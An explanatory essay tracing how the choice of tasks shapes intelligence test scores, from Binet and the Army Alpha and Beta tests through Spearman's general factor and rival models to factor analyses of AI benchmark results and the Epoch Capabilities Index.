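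The psychologists replaced such tasks with questions that a clerk could mark with a stencil. Binet had asked children to say in their own words what someone should do in a difficult situation, whereas Army Alpha, the written test, offered three reasons why cats are useful and had recruits mark the best one. Binet had also asked children to put jumbled words in order. On Alpha, recruits rearranged the words in their heads and marked only whether the resulting sentence was true or false. One sample in Official ASVAB's *Army Alpha* is "A sick man is always happy". Alpha also tested arithmetic, number series, analogies and general knowledge.

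The new format made marking more consistent, since two clerks with the same stencil would give the same score. But recruits no longer got credit for producing an answer, explaining it or noticing that a question had two sensible replies. Time limits were so short that few men could finish a section, so speed counted as part of intelligence. Scores also depended on familiarity with American life, such as knowing whether denim was a dance, a food, a fabric or a drink.

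About a quarter of the recruits could not read and write well enough to take Alpha properly, so a low score would have shown only that they could not read the questions. The psychologists created a second test for them, Army Beta, with mazes, number-checking, symbol-copying and pictures with missing parts. Examiners explained the tasks mainly through gestures and demonstrations. In a passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Yerkes’ Army Intelligence Tests*, the biologist and historian of science Stephen Jay Gould describes the intended sequence. Men who could read would take Alpha, those who could not read or who failed Alpha would take Beta, and those who failed Beta would be examined individually.

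Beta gave poor readers a chance to show abilities that Alpha had hidden, but it still required them to use a pencil, write numerals, understand a stranger's gestures and work against the clock. Some pictures showed objects such as a phonograph, which a farm labourer or a recent immigrant might never have seen. Camps also differed in how well a man had to read before examiners gave him Alpha, so two equally weak readers could take different tests.

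Yerkes and his colleagues presented the army test results as measures of native ability, according to the historian Daniel Kevles, cited in Slate. The army's own figures gave reason to doubt this, because the correlation between scores and years of schooling was about 0.75. Clever boys may have stayed at school longer, but schooling could also have raised their scores, and a single wartime test could not separate these effects.

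The army had chosen its test tasks for speed, but the psychologist Carl Brigham used the results as evidence about whole nations when he compared immigrant groups in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). Yerkes recommended the book in a foreword that linked its findings to "the menace of race deterioration". Brigham found that immigrants scored higher the longer they had lived in the United States, and that those with more than twenty years' residence came close to the native-born average. He concluded that earlier immigrants had been more intelligent. A simpler explanation is that people had learned English and become familiar with American tests and goods. Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930.

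### Equal averages for boys and girls

In 1916 Lewis Terman of Stanford University published an American revision of Binet's scale, the Stanford–Binet. Girls scored two or three IQ points higher than boys at most ages up to 13. They did better at tasks such as repeating sentences and finding rhymes, and boys did better at arithmetic reasoning and making change. The gap in average scores therefore depended partly on how many tasks of each kind Terman included.

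In *Measuring Intelligence*, Terman and Maud Merrill explain that when they revised the scale in 1937, they dropped some trial items with the largest sex differences because these were probably unfair, and tried to make the remaining differences cancel out. They reasoned that a large gap on one task could reflect different experience. A boy who had spent more time with tools might recognise a part more quickly without being more intelligent.

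A test designer can change which group scores higher on average by choosing which items to keep, without any change in the children's abilities. Suppose a draft test has 20 items. The pass rate for boys is 10 percentage points higher than for girls on five items and 10 points lower on three, and the other twelve show no difference. Boys will average 0.2 items more than girls (0.5 − 0.3). If the designer removes two of the items that favour boys, the averages become equal, and if the designer removes four, girls lead by 0.2.

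The equal averages on the 1937 scale are weak evidence that boys and girls are equally intelligent, because Terman and Merrill had worked towards that result. They are no better as evidence of a hidden difference. To find one, a researcher would need an independent reason for including some tasks and leaving out others, and would have to defend that reason. Terman and Merrill's decision to aim for equal averages probably changed little, since the gap on the 1916 scale was already small.

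Terman and Merrill did not balance the scale for social class. Children of professionals averaged about 20 IQ points more than children of day labourers, a far larger gap than the one between girls and boys. Differences in experience could also explain some of this gap, as the results from Brussels had suggested a generation earlier. Removing every task with a class difference might have left very little of the scale, and would have made it worse at predicting school results, which also differed by class. These are practical reasons to keep the tasks, but they do not show that the sex differences came from unfair items and the class differences from intelligence.

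### Performance tasks for adults

Binet and Simon designed their scale for children, and admitted that a pupil who passed all the hardest tasks might be more capable than the scale could show. Psychologists extended it to adults, but many tasks still felt like schoolwork, and a mental age means little for a forty-year-old.

David Wechsler encountered these problems at Bellevue, a public psychiatric hospital in New York. His patients included people with little education and people who spoke English poorly, and he had to assess them all. Wechsler had tested soldiers during the war and knew that the army's examiners kept their non-verbal tasks mainly for men who failed the verbal ones. Everyone who took his Wechsler–Bellevue scale, published in 1939, did both kinds.

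The verbal half of Wechsler's test covered general information, comprehension, arithmetic, memory for digits and finding similarities between things, with vocabulary as an alternate. The performance half consisted of putting pictures in order, finding missing parts, copying patterns with coloured blocks, assembling cut-up figures and matching symbols to digits. He took several of these tasks from the army's tests. He converted each subtest to a common scale with an average of 10 and gave the two halves equal weight in the full IQ.

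Suppose a bricklayer who left school at twelve scores 7 on every verbal subtest and 11 on every performance subtest. On a purely verbal test his average would be 7, well below normal. On Wechsler's scale it is 9, only slightly below normal. If Wechsler had given the verbal half twice as much weight, it would have been about 8.3. A well-read clerk who did poorly on the performance subtests would score lower on Wechsler's scale than on a purely verbal test.

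Wechsler had good clinical reasons for including both verbal and performance tasks, because a doctor might learn something about a patient from a large gap between the two scores. But those reasons did not require weighting the two halves equally. Wechsler defined intelligence broadly, as a general capacity to act with purpose, think rationally and deal with one's surroundings, and many mixtures of tasks would fit that definition.

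He also compared people with others of their own age. Older adults tended to do worse on the timed performance tasks, so a man of sixty could have an average IQ with a raw score that would be poor at twenty-five. This made sense for judging whether a patient had declined more than was usual for their age. An employer who needed someone to assemble parts quickly would have learned more from the raw score.

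Wechsler had widened the battery, but he did not think it captured everything in his own definition of intelligence. In the early 1940s he argued that drive, persistence and similar traits also contributed to intelligent behaviour, though his subtests did not measure them. Binet and Simon had said something similar about character. No one could tell from either battery how much the missing traits mattered without also measuring outcomes that those traits might affect.

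### What soldiers do besides technical work

In the 1980s, the US Army ran Project A, a large research programme on how to select and assign enlisted soldiers. McHenry, Hough and colleagues (1990), in *Project A Validity Results*, analysed data on 4,039 soldiers in nine jobs. The soldiers took tests of general cognitive ability, spatial ability and coordination, and answered questionnaires about their temperament, interests and preferences.

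The researchers distinguished five parts of job performance, using hands-on tests, written tests of job knowledge, ratings by supervisors and fellow soldiers, and personnel records. Core technical proficiency covered the central tasks of a soldier's own job, which for a mechanic included repairing vehicles. General soldiering covered tasks that everyone had to know, such as first aid. The other three parts were effort and leadership, personal discipline, and physical fitness and military bearing.

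The table shows the correlations between two kinds of predictor and each part of performance, averaged across the nine jobs. The researchers adjusted the figures upwards because the army had already turned away many low scorers, which makes the correlations smaller than they would be among all applicants.

| Part of job performance | General cognitive ability | Temperament |
|---|---|---|
| Core technical proficiency | 0.63 | 0.26 |
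| General soldiering proficiency | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Effort and leadership | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Personal discipline | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Physical fitness and military bearing | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in an outcome that a predictor accounts for statistically. Cognitive ability accounted for about 40% of the differences in core technical proficiency but less than 3% of those in personal discipline, compared with about 10% for temperament. The two predicted effort and leadership about equally well.

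A commander who cared only about getting vehicles repaired could reasonably call cognitive ability the main thing to test for, but the same scores would be much less useful to one who had to keep a unit out of trouble on a long posting. Even with the same soldiers and tests, cognitive ability seems more general when technical work is the only outcome that counts.

The way the researchers measured each outcome may explain part of the contrast. They assessed technical proficiency partly through written tests, and soldiers who do well on one written test tend to do well on others. They assessed discipline largely through ratings and records, which are less precise. But that imprecision should weaken every predictor, and temperament still predicted discipline twice as strongly as cognitive ability did.

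The temperament figures might be weaker if an army used the questionnaires for selection, because applicants have more reason than these soldiers to describe themselves as hard-working and obedient. The soldiers already had their jobs and little to gain from flattering themselves.

### How much successful prediction proves

Defenders of intelligence tests can reply that the batteries worked, whatever the reasons behind their tasks. Binet's scale agreed with school standing, and the cognitive tests in Project A predicted technical performance well. Reviews of many occupations also find that general mental ability correlates with job performance, though they disagree about how strongly. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51 in 1998. Paul Sackett and colleagues thought earlier reviewers had over-corrected for restricted ranges of applicants, and in 2022 they estimated 0.31.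 Even a correlation of 0.31 is useful to an employer choosing among hundreds of people.

The Army Alpha and Beta tests used very different tasks, yet their scores correlated at about 0.8 among men who took both. That is hard to explain if the tasks were chosen arbitrarily, and it is good evidence against the view that the tests measured only their designers' prejudices. Psychologists who believe in a general factor of intelligence rely heavily on results of this kind.

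Successful prediction is a weaker defence of the particular choice of tasks. Binet and Simon set their norms with pupils who were doing normally at school and treated agreement with the schools as a sign of success, so some of the later agreement came from the way they designed the test. Job performance gives more independent evidence, because they did not choose their tasks to match work such as a mechanic's. But it is not fully independent, because many jobs require training courses with written examinations, and employers often use similar tests to select applicants.

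A test that correlates with performance across a whole group can also be inaccurate for some of its members. The Army Alpha test may have predicted reasonably well how quickly American-born recruits would learn, but underestimated a capable man who had arrived from Italy two years before. To find out, the army would have needed to compare the later performance of immigrant and native-born soldiers with equal scores.

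A high correlation with one outcome doesn't show whether a test battery omits something important for another. The army's cognitive tests predicted technical proficiency well, and researchers would have missed their weakness in predicting discipline if they hadn't also collected ratings and disciplinary records.

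## The general factor: the argument that the choice of tasks hardly matters

The army's cognitive tests predicted discipline poorly, but discipline arguably depends more on character than on intellect. A defender of intelligence tests can accept that result and still argue that the choice of tasks hardly matters for ranking people by mental ability. In 1927 the English psychologist Charles Spearman called this idea the indifference of the indicator. He thought that every mental task draws to some extent on the same general ability, so any large and varied battery of tasks will rank people in much the same order. Researchers still rely on this idea, as Haworth and colleagues (2009) did to justify pooling six twin studies that had used different tests.

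### Spearman's schoolchildren

The idea began with data that Spearman published in *General Intelligence* (1904). At a village school he tested how finely children could distinguish sounds, shades and weights. Three people also graded the children's intelligence, one on school performance and two on common sense. Pairing each sense with each grading gave nine correlations. All nine were positive, with an average of 0.38, whereas about half should have been negative if the senses had nothing to do with intelligence.

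Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern, in which scores on all the tests in a battery correlate positively. Even opponents of Spearman's explanation accept that the pattern exists. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) calls it robust across tasks and populations.

Spearman believed that measurement error hid a much stronger relationship. The gradings of intelligence correlated with one another at only 0.55 on average, and the sensory tests at 0.25. He therefore divided the observed correlation of 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25), which gives slightly more than 1, and after checking with a second method he settled on 1.00. He concluded that what the gradings had in common was exactly what the sensory tests had in common. But no true correlation can exceed 1, and Spearman warned that the first formula overshoots when the measurements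 it combines come from different abilities, as hearing, sight and touch may well be.

His second, better line of evidence came from a preparatory school, where he compared 22 pupils' ranks in four subjects with their musical ability and how well they could tell notes apart.

| Correlation with | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling notes apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
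| Musical ability | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. If two tests share only one factor, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings on it. Each number in the first row should then be the same multiple of the number below it. The actual ratios are 1.05, 1.14, 1.06 and 0.88, which are fairly close to one another for such a small group.

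Later psychologists extracted factors from whole tables of correlations. The simplest method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of all the test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. The share of the variance that this total explains is the average of the squared loadings. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) put the general factor's usual share at 40–60%.

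### Why a long battery would make the tasks interchangeable

The argument that the choice of tasks hardly matters rests on two premises. The first is the positive manifold, the positive correlations among scores on different tests. The second is that one common factor produces these correlations, while the rest of each score is specific to the test. In a long battery, the specific parts then average out, because someone with a special knack for one task will probably lack it for another. This leaves the common factor, which is the same in every battery.

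Suppose every test has a loading of λ on the common factor. Two batteries of *n* tests each, with no test in common, will have total scores that correlate at

*r* = *n*λ² / (1 + (*n* − 1)λ²).

If each test has a loading of 0.6 on the general factor, two single tests correlate at 0.36, two batteries of ten tests at 0.85, and two batteries of thirty at 0.94. The formula does not include the content of the tests. Tests with weaker loadings also work if there are enough of them. With a loading of 0.3, each battery needs 57 tests for the two batteries to correlate at 0.85.

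Spearman saw a practical use for this in 1904. Critics of public examinations complained that high marks in Greek syntax did not show that a man could command troops or administer a province. Spearman wanted to measure how strongly the examination and the post each depended on general intelligence, and how much other qualities such as honesty and zeal mattered. If both depended heavily on general intelligence, Greek syntax could be a good test for a provincial governor even though it resembled no part of the job.

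### Different batteries, the same factor

If the argument is right, general factors extracted from different test batteries should be nearly identical. Wendy Johnson and colleagues tested this in 2004 with 436 adults who had taken three batteries, one of them Wechsler's adult scale. The correlations between the three general factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Still just 1 g* (2008), using data from 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries. Unlike the earlier batteries, these had few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. The seamen were also more alike in ability than a general sample, which normally lowers correlations. Even so, the general factors correlated at 0.95 or more, except where one of the batteries was the Cattell Culture Fair Test. It has four very similar tasks in which people reason about patterns of shapes, and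 the lowest correlation between its factor and another battery's was 0.77.

Results for children's tests are similar. In *Are the General Factors From Different Child and Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?*, Floyd and colleagues (2013) found strong correlations between the general factors of six tests in five samples, each of 83 to 200 children and adolescents.

This is strong evidence for indifference and a challenge to the view that test designers' choices determine everything. But these correlations are between factors, which statisticians estimate after removing measurement error and whatever is specific to each test. A person's test score still includes both. In the calculation above, the two batteries share exactly the same common factor, but their total scores, from ten tests each, correlate at only 0.85.

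In the exceptional case, the correlation of 0.77 means that the two factors share about 59% of their variance. The four pattern tasks all depend on general ability but also on whatever makes a person good at that type of puzzle, and factor analysis of those four tasks alone cannot separate the two. The batteries that agreed almost perfectly were broad, but their designers had borrowed from one another for decades, as Wechsler did from the army, so their agreement is weaker evidence about tasks outside that tradition.

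### Other ways to get positive correlations

The second premise, that a single common factor produces the correlations, is much more controversial than the first. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson challenged it in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916) with ten "tests" made of dice. A boy's score on each test was the total of certain dice. Some dice counted towards only one test and others towards several, but none counted towards more than five.

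Two such tests correlate because they share dice. The correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the number of dice in each test. One of Thomson's tests used 20 dice and another 21, with five in common, so they correlated at 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to simulate a class of 36 boys. The results passed Spearman's check for a general factor, although Thomson had built the tests without one. He calculated that it would take more than a thousand subjects to distinguish his dice from a set with a real general factor.

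Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice in advance to get this result. Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random, but argued that Spearman's check could not detect it. He called the existence of general ability an open question and did not claim to have disproved it.

In later versions, Thomson proposed that the mind contains many small elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a random sample of them. If two tests use fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the bonds, their expected correlation is √(*p*₁*p*₂). Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, replies that this is just the product of two loadings, √*p*₁ and √*p*₂. Tredoux argues that if any bond can help with any test, each bond is a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has only renamed Spearman's factor.

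Tredoux is right about the algebra, and on this version the choice of tasks still hardly matters, because a large battery of any kind will test most of the bonds. That conclusion fails if different kinds of task draw on largely separate sets of bonds. A battery of verbal tests would then leave most of the bonds for spatial tasks untested.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings, though they should need few bonds. They added that repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, though the two tasks should share many bonds. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that these findings are robust.

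The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed separate abilities instead. In 1938 he published an analysis of 56 tests that university students had taken. He positioned several factors so that each test loaded mainly on one or a few of them, rather than looking for one factor that explained as much as possible. He identified abilities such as verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation and memory. On this account, a total score is an average of different abilities, and it depends on how many tests of each the designer includes.

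Thurstone's students probably differed less in general ability than the public does, which would have made a general factor harder to see. When he later studied schoolchildren, their separate abilities correlated, and a general factor could explain the correlations. Many psychologists now combine the general factor and separate abilities in a hierarchy, as in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory.

In the mutualism model, van der Maas and colleagues explain the positive manifold through development. Their comparison is with lakes. A lake with clear water may also have more plants and more fish, without any single "lake quality" behind all three, because each helps the others to thrive. In the same way, a better memory helps a child to learn strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The level *x* of each ability *i* changes according to

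d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ,

where *a* is the ability's growth rate, *K* is the limit it would reach alone, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability *j*. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so each ability settles at its own limit plus a contribution from every other ability.

The main simulation had 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits on these abilities were independent, so nobody had a built-in general advantage. *M* was 0.05 between every pair of abilities. If all of a person's limits are 3, each ability settles at 12. Raising one limit by a point raises that ability by 1.14 points and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. These small spillovers were enough to produce correlations of around 0.5 between abilities, and a single factor fitted the data well.

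Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, introduced in 2016, is closer to Thomson's but specifies the elements. Most tests require some attention processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, as well as processes specific to words, space or another domain. Different tests require different attention processes, and no single process is necessary for every item. Attention can also be a bottleneck, because someone who loses track of a problem will get it wrong however good their spatial skills are.

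Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 independent processes, 50 of them for attention. An average verbal or spatial item used six attention processes and 14 from its own domain, while an average reasoning item used 14 attention processes and six from its own domain. A model with a general factor at the top fitted the scores very well, even though the simulated people had no general ability.

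In the simulation, three types of attention process each contributed separately to the general factor, but when Conway and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies of real people, only one type did. They attribute the discrepancy largely to problems with how those studies measured attention. That explanation is plausible, but the theory still lacks direct confirmation.

### Why the correlations cannot settle it

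All these theories predict a positive manifold, so observing one cannot show which theory is right. Testing more people would make the correlations more precise but would not solve this problem. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues point out that a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same variances and correlations. Bartholomew and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, likewise describe Thomson's bonds and Spearman's factor as statistically indistinguishable, though radically different as accounts of the brain.

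Other kinds of evidence may help. Mutualism implies that abilities should become more closely correlated as children grow, but Gilles Gignac objected that the general factor is stable from about the age of three. Supporters of mutualism dispute his reading of the model. The model also implies that improving one ability should improve others. Such transfer is often weak and limited to related skills, but the model can work with weak links between abilities, so this finding is hard to count for or against it. A weakness of Spearman's theory is that psychologists still do not agree, after a century, on what the general factor is.

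The disagreement matters most for tasks that nobody has tested. If one ability drives performance on those tasks too, existing scores should predict how well a system will do on them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that IQ is instead an index of specific abilities. A consumer price index is useful, but it does not cause prices, and an index of only food and rent can miss a sharp rise in the cost of medicine. If they are right, a test battery's total score predicts performance on a new task only to the extent that the task uses the same processes as the old ones, or that skill at it has developed alongside skill at them.

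### A narrower battery can look more unified

Suppose there are only two kinds of mental test, verbal and spatial. Any two tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8, and a verbal test correlates with a spatial test at 0.3. All the correlations are positive, so any battery of these tests will show a positive manifold.

One designer chooses three tests of each kind, and another chooses five verbal tests and one spatial test. Principal component analysis gives the following results for the first factor:

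| Battery | Variance explained | Loadings of verbal tests | Loadings of spatial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three verbal, three spatial | 58% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Five verbal, one spatial | 72% | 0.91 | 0.41 |

The second battery is narrower than the first, and its first factor is mostly verbal. Yet by the usual statistics it looks like the better measure of general ability, because that factor explains more of the variance and five of the six tests have very high loadings. The sixth, a spatial test, looks like a poor indicator because the battery has no other spatial tests. In the first battery, a spatial test with the same correlations loads as highly as any other test.

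A third designer who chose five spatial tests and one verbal test would get the second designer's numbers with verbal and spatial swapped. Both could report a dominant factor that explains 72% of the variance. Yet if their batteries had no tests in common, the factor scores would correlate at only 0.49. Factor scores from two balanced batteries, each with three verbal and three spatial tests, would correlate at 0.94 even if all the tests were different.

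The indifference of the indicator therefore holds only among balanced batteries. The Dutch results fit this pattern, with near-perfect agreement among the broad batteries and less for the one built from a single type of task. Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 data sets for his survey, likewise concluded that the tests in a battery affect the general factor it produces.

### How varied is varied enough

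In 1904, Spearman limited his law to tests that were "at all dissimilar". He had found that two kinds of Latin exercise at the preparatory school shared something with each other that they did not share with two kinds of French exercise. After correction for error, what the Latin exercises had in common correlated at 0.86, not 1, with what the French exercises had in common. Conway and colleagues, who reject general ability altogether, similarly hold that "intelligence is best measured by a diverse battery of tests".

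Both sides' arguments therefore imply that the choice of tasks matters. One spatial test may be able to replace another, but the designer still has to know that spatial tasks exist and decide how many to include. Factor analysis cannot reveal a kind of task that the tests leave out. If the second designer replaced the only spatial test with a sixth verbal one, the first factor would explain 83% of the variance and every test would load 0.91 on it, but the total score would correlate with a spatial test at only 0.33.

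The designer would need an independent description of the task universe to find the gap, as with Lawshe's expert ratings. The designer therefore still has to establish content validity, which indifference was supposed to make unnecessary. Factor studies of AI systems have the same difficulty, since they can include only tasks that already have benchmarks.

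## Whether AI benchmark scores reflect one general ability

Researchers run factor studies on AI systems by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, a pattern called a positive manifold that also appears in people's test scores. When Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73. The median for pairs in the same category was 0.79, not much higher than the 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

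Even so, with a correlation of 0.68, two benchmarks will rank about a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders if scores are roughly normally distributed.

### The first factor studies

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews the early work. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a Stanford University benchmark collection. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension, the largest factor, correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (adjustable values), the usual measure of its size. With so few models, the statistical fit was poor by the standards of social science.

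In a 2024 study, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 AI models on 12 tests. They could not get an acceptable fit when they grouped the tests by the abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. A simpler statistical model fit better, with one factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge, and a general factor on which the tests loaded at 0.81 on average. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40–60% among people. Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this achievement rather than intelligence, because they saw little evidence of the kind of reasoning that people apply to unfamiliar problems.

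Later studies disagree about how many factors there are. Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, points out that the count depends as much on the rule for when to stop extracting factors as on the data. The size of the first factor depends less on that rule, and nearly every study finds a large first factor.

### A second component that looked like Claude

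In 2025 Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remained after the first component. It covered benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. Many scores were missing, so Epoch filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. This probably made the models look a little more alike than they are.

The first component captured about half the variance, and the weights that Epoch lists for it are all positive and similar in size. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weights to tests of multi-step computer use or office work, and negative weights to video questions, visual puzzles and the hardest FrontierMath problems. A colleague of the author said this pattern described Claude. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Anthropic's, and the five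 lowest were all OpenAI's.

Epoch describes two possible worlds that would both produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and companies improve them all at once because customers want them all. Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming work over many steps, and its models had not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

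Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability matters mainly for predicting performance in domains that nobody tests or trains for, such as childcare. If they do, a model that does well on the usual benchmarks should also be good at planning a toddler's day. Otherwise, there is no particular reason to expect it to be.

### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

Krakauer followed the first component over time, using published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. His main battery had four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (contest problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). He analysed each period's models separately.

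| Period | Models with all four scores | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that companies all took the same approach until about March 2024, building larger models on more data, and that their models then became less alike as they began to specialise.

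The drop to 64% is weak evidence for this. Krakauer warns that four models and four benchmarks are too few for the usual significance test, and he calls the second factor in that period a descriptive observation. With only four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would on average give a first component with more than half the variance, so 64% is compatible with a general factor that has either weakened slightly or disappeared. Saturation could also have contributed to the drop. When nearly every new model scores above 90% on MMLU and GSM8K, the small remaining differences are mostly noise, which does not correlate across benchmarks.

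Krakauer's five-benchmark battery, which adds GPQA Diamond, gives somewhat better evidence. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. In both periods, one factor passed the significance test and no second factor came close to passing. When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component of the four-benchmark battery never fell below 90% of the variance.

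Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the pooled scores on the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he reads them as trade-offs in which models improve at one kind of task at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces most of this effect. When five tests load almost equally on the first component, as these do, the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, so their correlations will average about −0.25 even without a trade-off. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Contest mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53).

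### Why models are not like a sample of people

Scores on different AI benchmarks can correlate because the models being compared were released years apart. As Epoch AI puts it, models separated by years differ on almost any task. A school would see a less extreme version of this problem if it pooled test results from pupils aged five to fifteen. Every score would correlate with every other, and with shoe size, because older children do better on every test and have bigger feet.

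In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in benchmark scores. If scores on those two benchmarks were related only because both rise over time, they would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the first component's share of the variance across the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. The trend therefore explains some, but not most, of the positive correlation among the benchmarks.

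Zhu found a similar pattern on newer models, using data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The main sample has 96 configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first factor explained 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date accounted for about half of the differences in scores on that factor. Adjusting for date lowered the share to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was so wide that the true drop could be zero. Zhu acknowledges that this adjustment also removes real improvement in newer models.

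Model size has a similar effect to time. Developers can make a model better at most things by giving it more parameters, data and computing power, which has no counterpart in human psychology. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" therefore adds size to the factor model. In an ordinary factor model, a score is a weighted sum of a few abilities plus error. In Kearns's version, those abilities depend on the logarithm of the parameter count. An S-shaped curve connects ability to score, because a multiple-choice score cannot exceed 100% or fall far below the rate for guessing.

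Kearns fitted both versions of the factor model to the scores of 4,395 open language models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and logic puzzles. The ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. The structured one split that factor into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion and mostly reflected the size of the language models.

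The results only weakly support this conclusion. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the split was almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve broke up the dominant factor and adding size made little difference. All three factors in the structured model also still increase with size. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size matters, but a fairly strong positive manifold remains.

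Near-copies of one model also make these samples hard to interpret. Anyone can download an open model, retrain it slightly and submit it to a leaderboard under a new name. Ilić and Gignac discarded all but 591 of their initial 3,862 models, largely because the others were redundant. Kearns kept nearly all the models on a later version of the same leaderboard, so that sample of 4,395 contains far fewer independent models. But near-copies do not always inflate the general factor. When Zhu merged the different settings of each model, the first factor's share rose to 90.2%.

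Correlations between benchmark scores can also come from how companies train and select their models. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they may acquire the same unrelated skills together. Companies know which benchmarks people will quote, and they train for all of them. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, which would keep some models with uneven abilities out of the data.

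A correlation between mathematics and coding scores among AI models partly reflects what a dozen companies decided to work on. The general factor estimated from such correlations could therefore change if those companies changed their priorities next year. Correlations among human abilities, such as vocabulary and spatial skill, are different because they reflect how minds develop under many different circumstances that no test designer controls.

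### How the battery changes the size of the factor

AI studies also seem to find a stronger first factor in narrower batteries. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers 10 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks, and the first component explained 95% of the variance. *Messier* (2026) covers more varied tasks, which models carry out as agents over many steps. It groups the tasks into programming, research and reasoning, business workflows, operating a graphical interface, and calling software functions. The first component explained 54.8% of the variance across these five groups and 55 models, but only 25% to 33.5% across individual benchmarks.

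Part of this contrast comes from differences in measurement. An average over many tasks is less noisy than a single benchmark, and *Messier* has many gaps in its data because most models took only a few of the tests. The level of detail affects results even more when researchers analyse individual tasks. *BenchScope* (2026) finds that the first component explains 50.5% of the variance among the tasks of SWE-bench Verified but 16.5% among those of BigCodeBench, although both test programming. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Still, the agent results are a reason not to treat the 92% from four older benchmarks as a general fact about AI.

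### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A capability index assumes a single dimension of ability and places every model on it. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method can compare old and new models that may share no useful test because benchmarks now saturate so quickly.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

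score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is a standard formula from educational testing, where it relates a pupil's ability to the chance of a correct answer. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150 it should score 59% and 72%.

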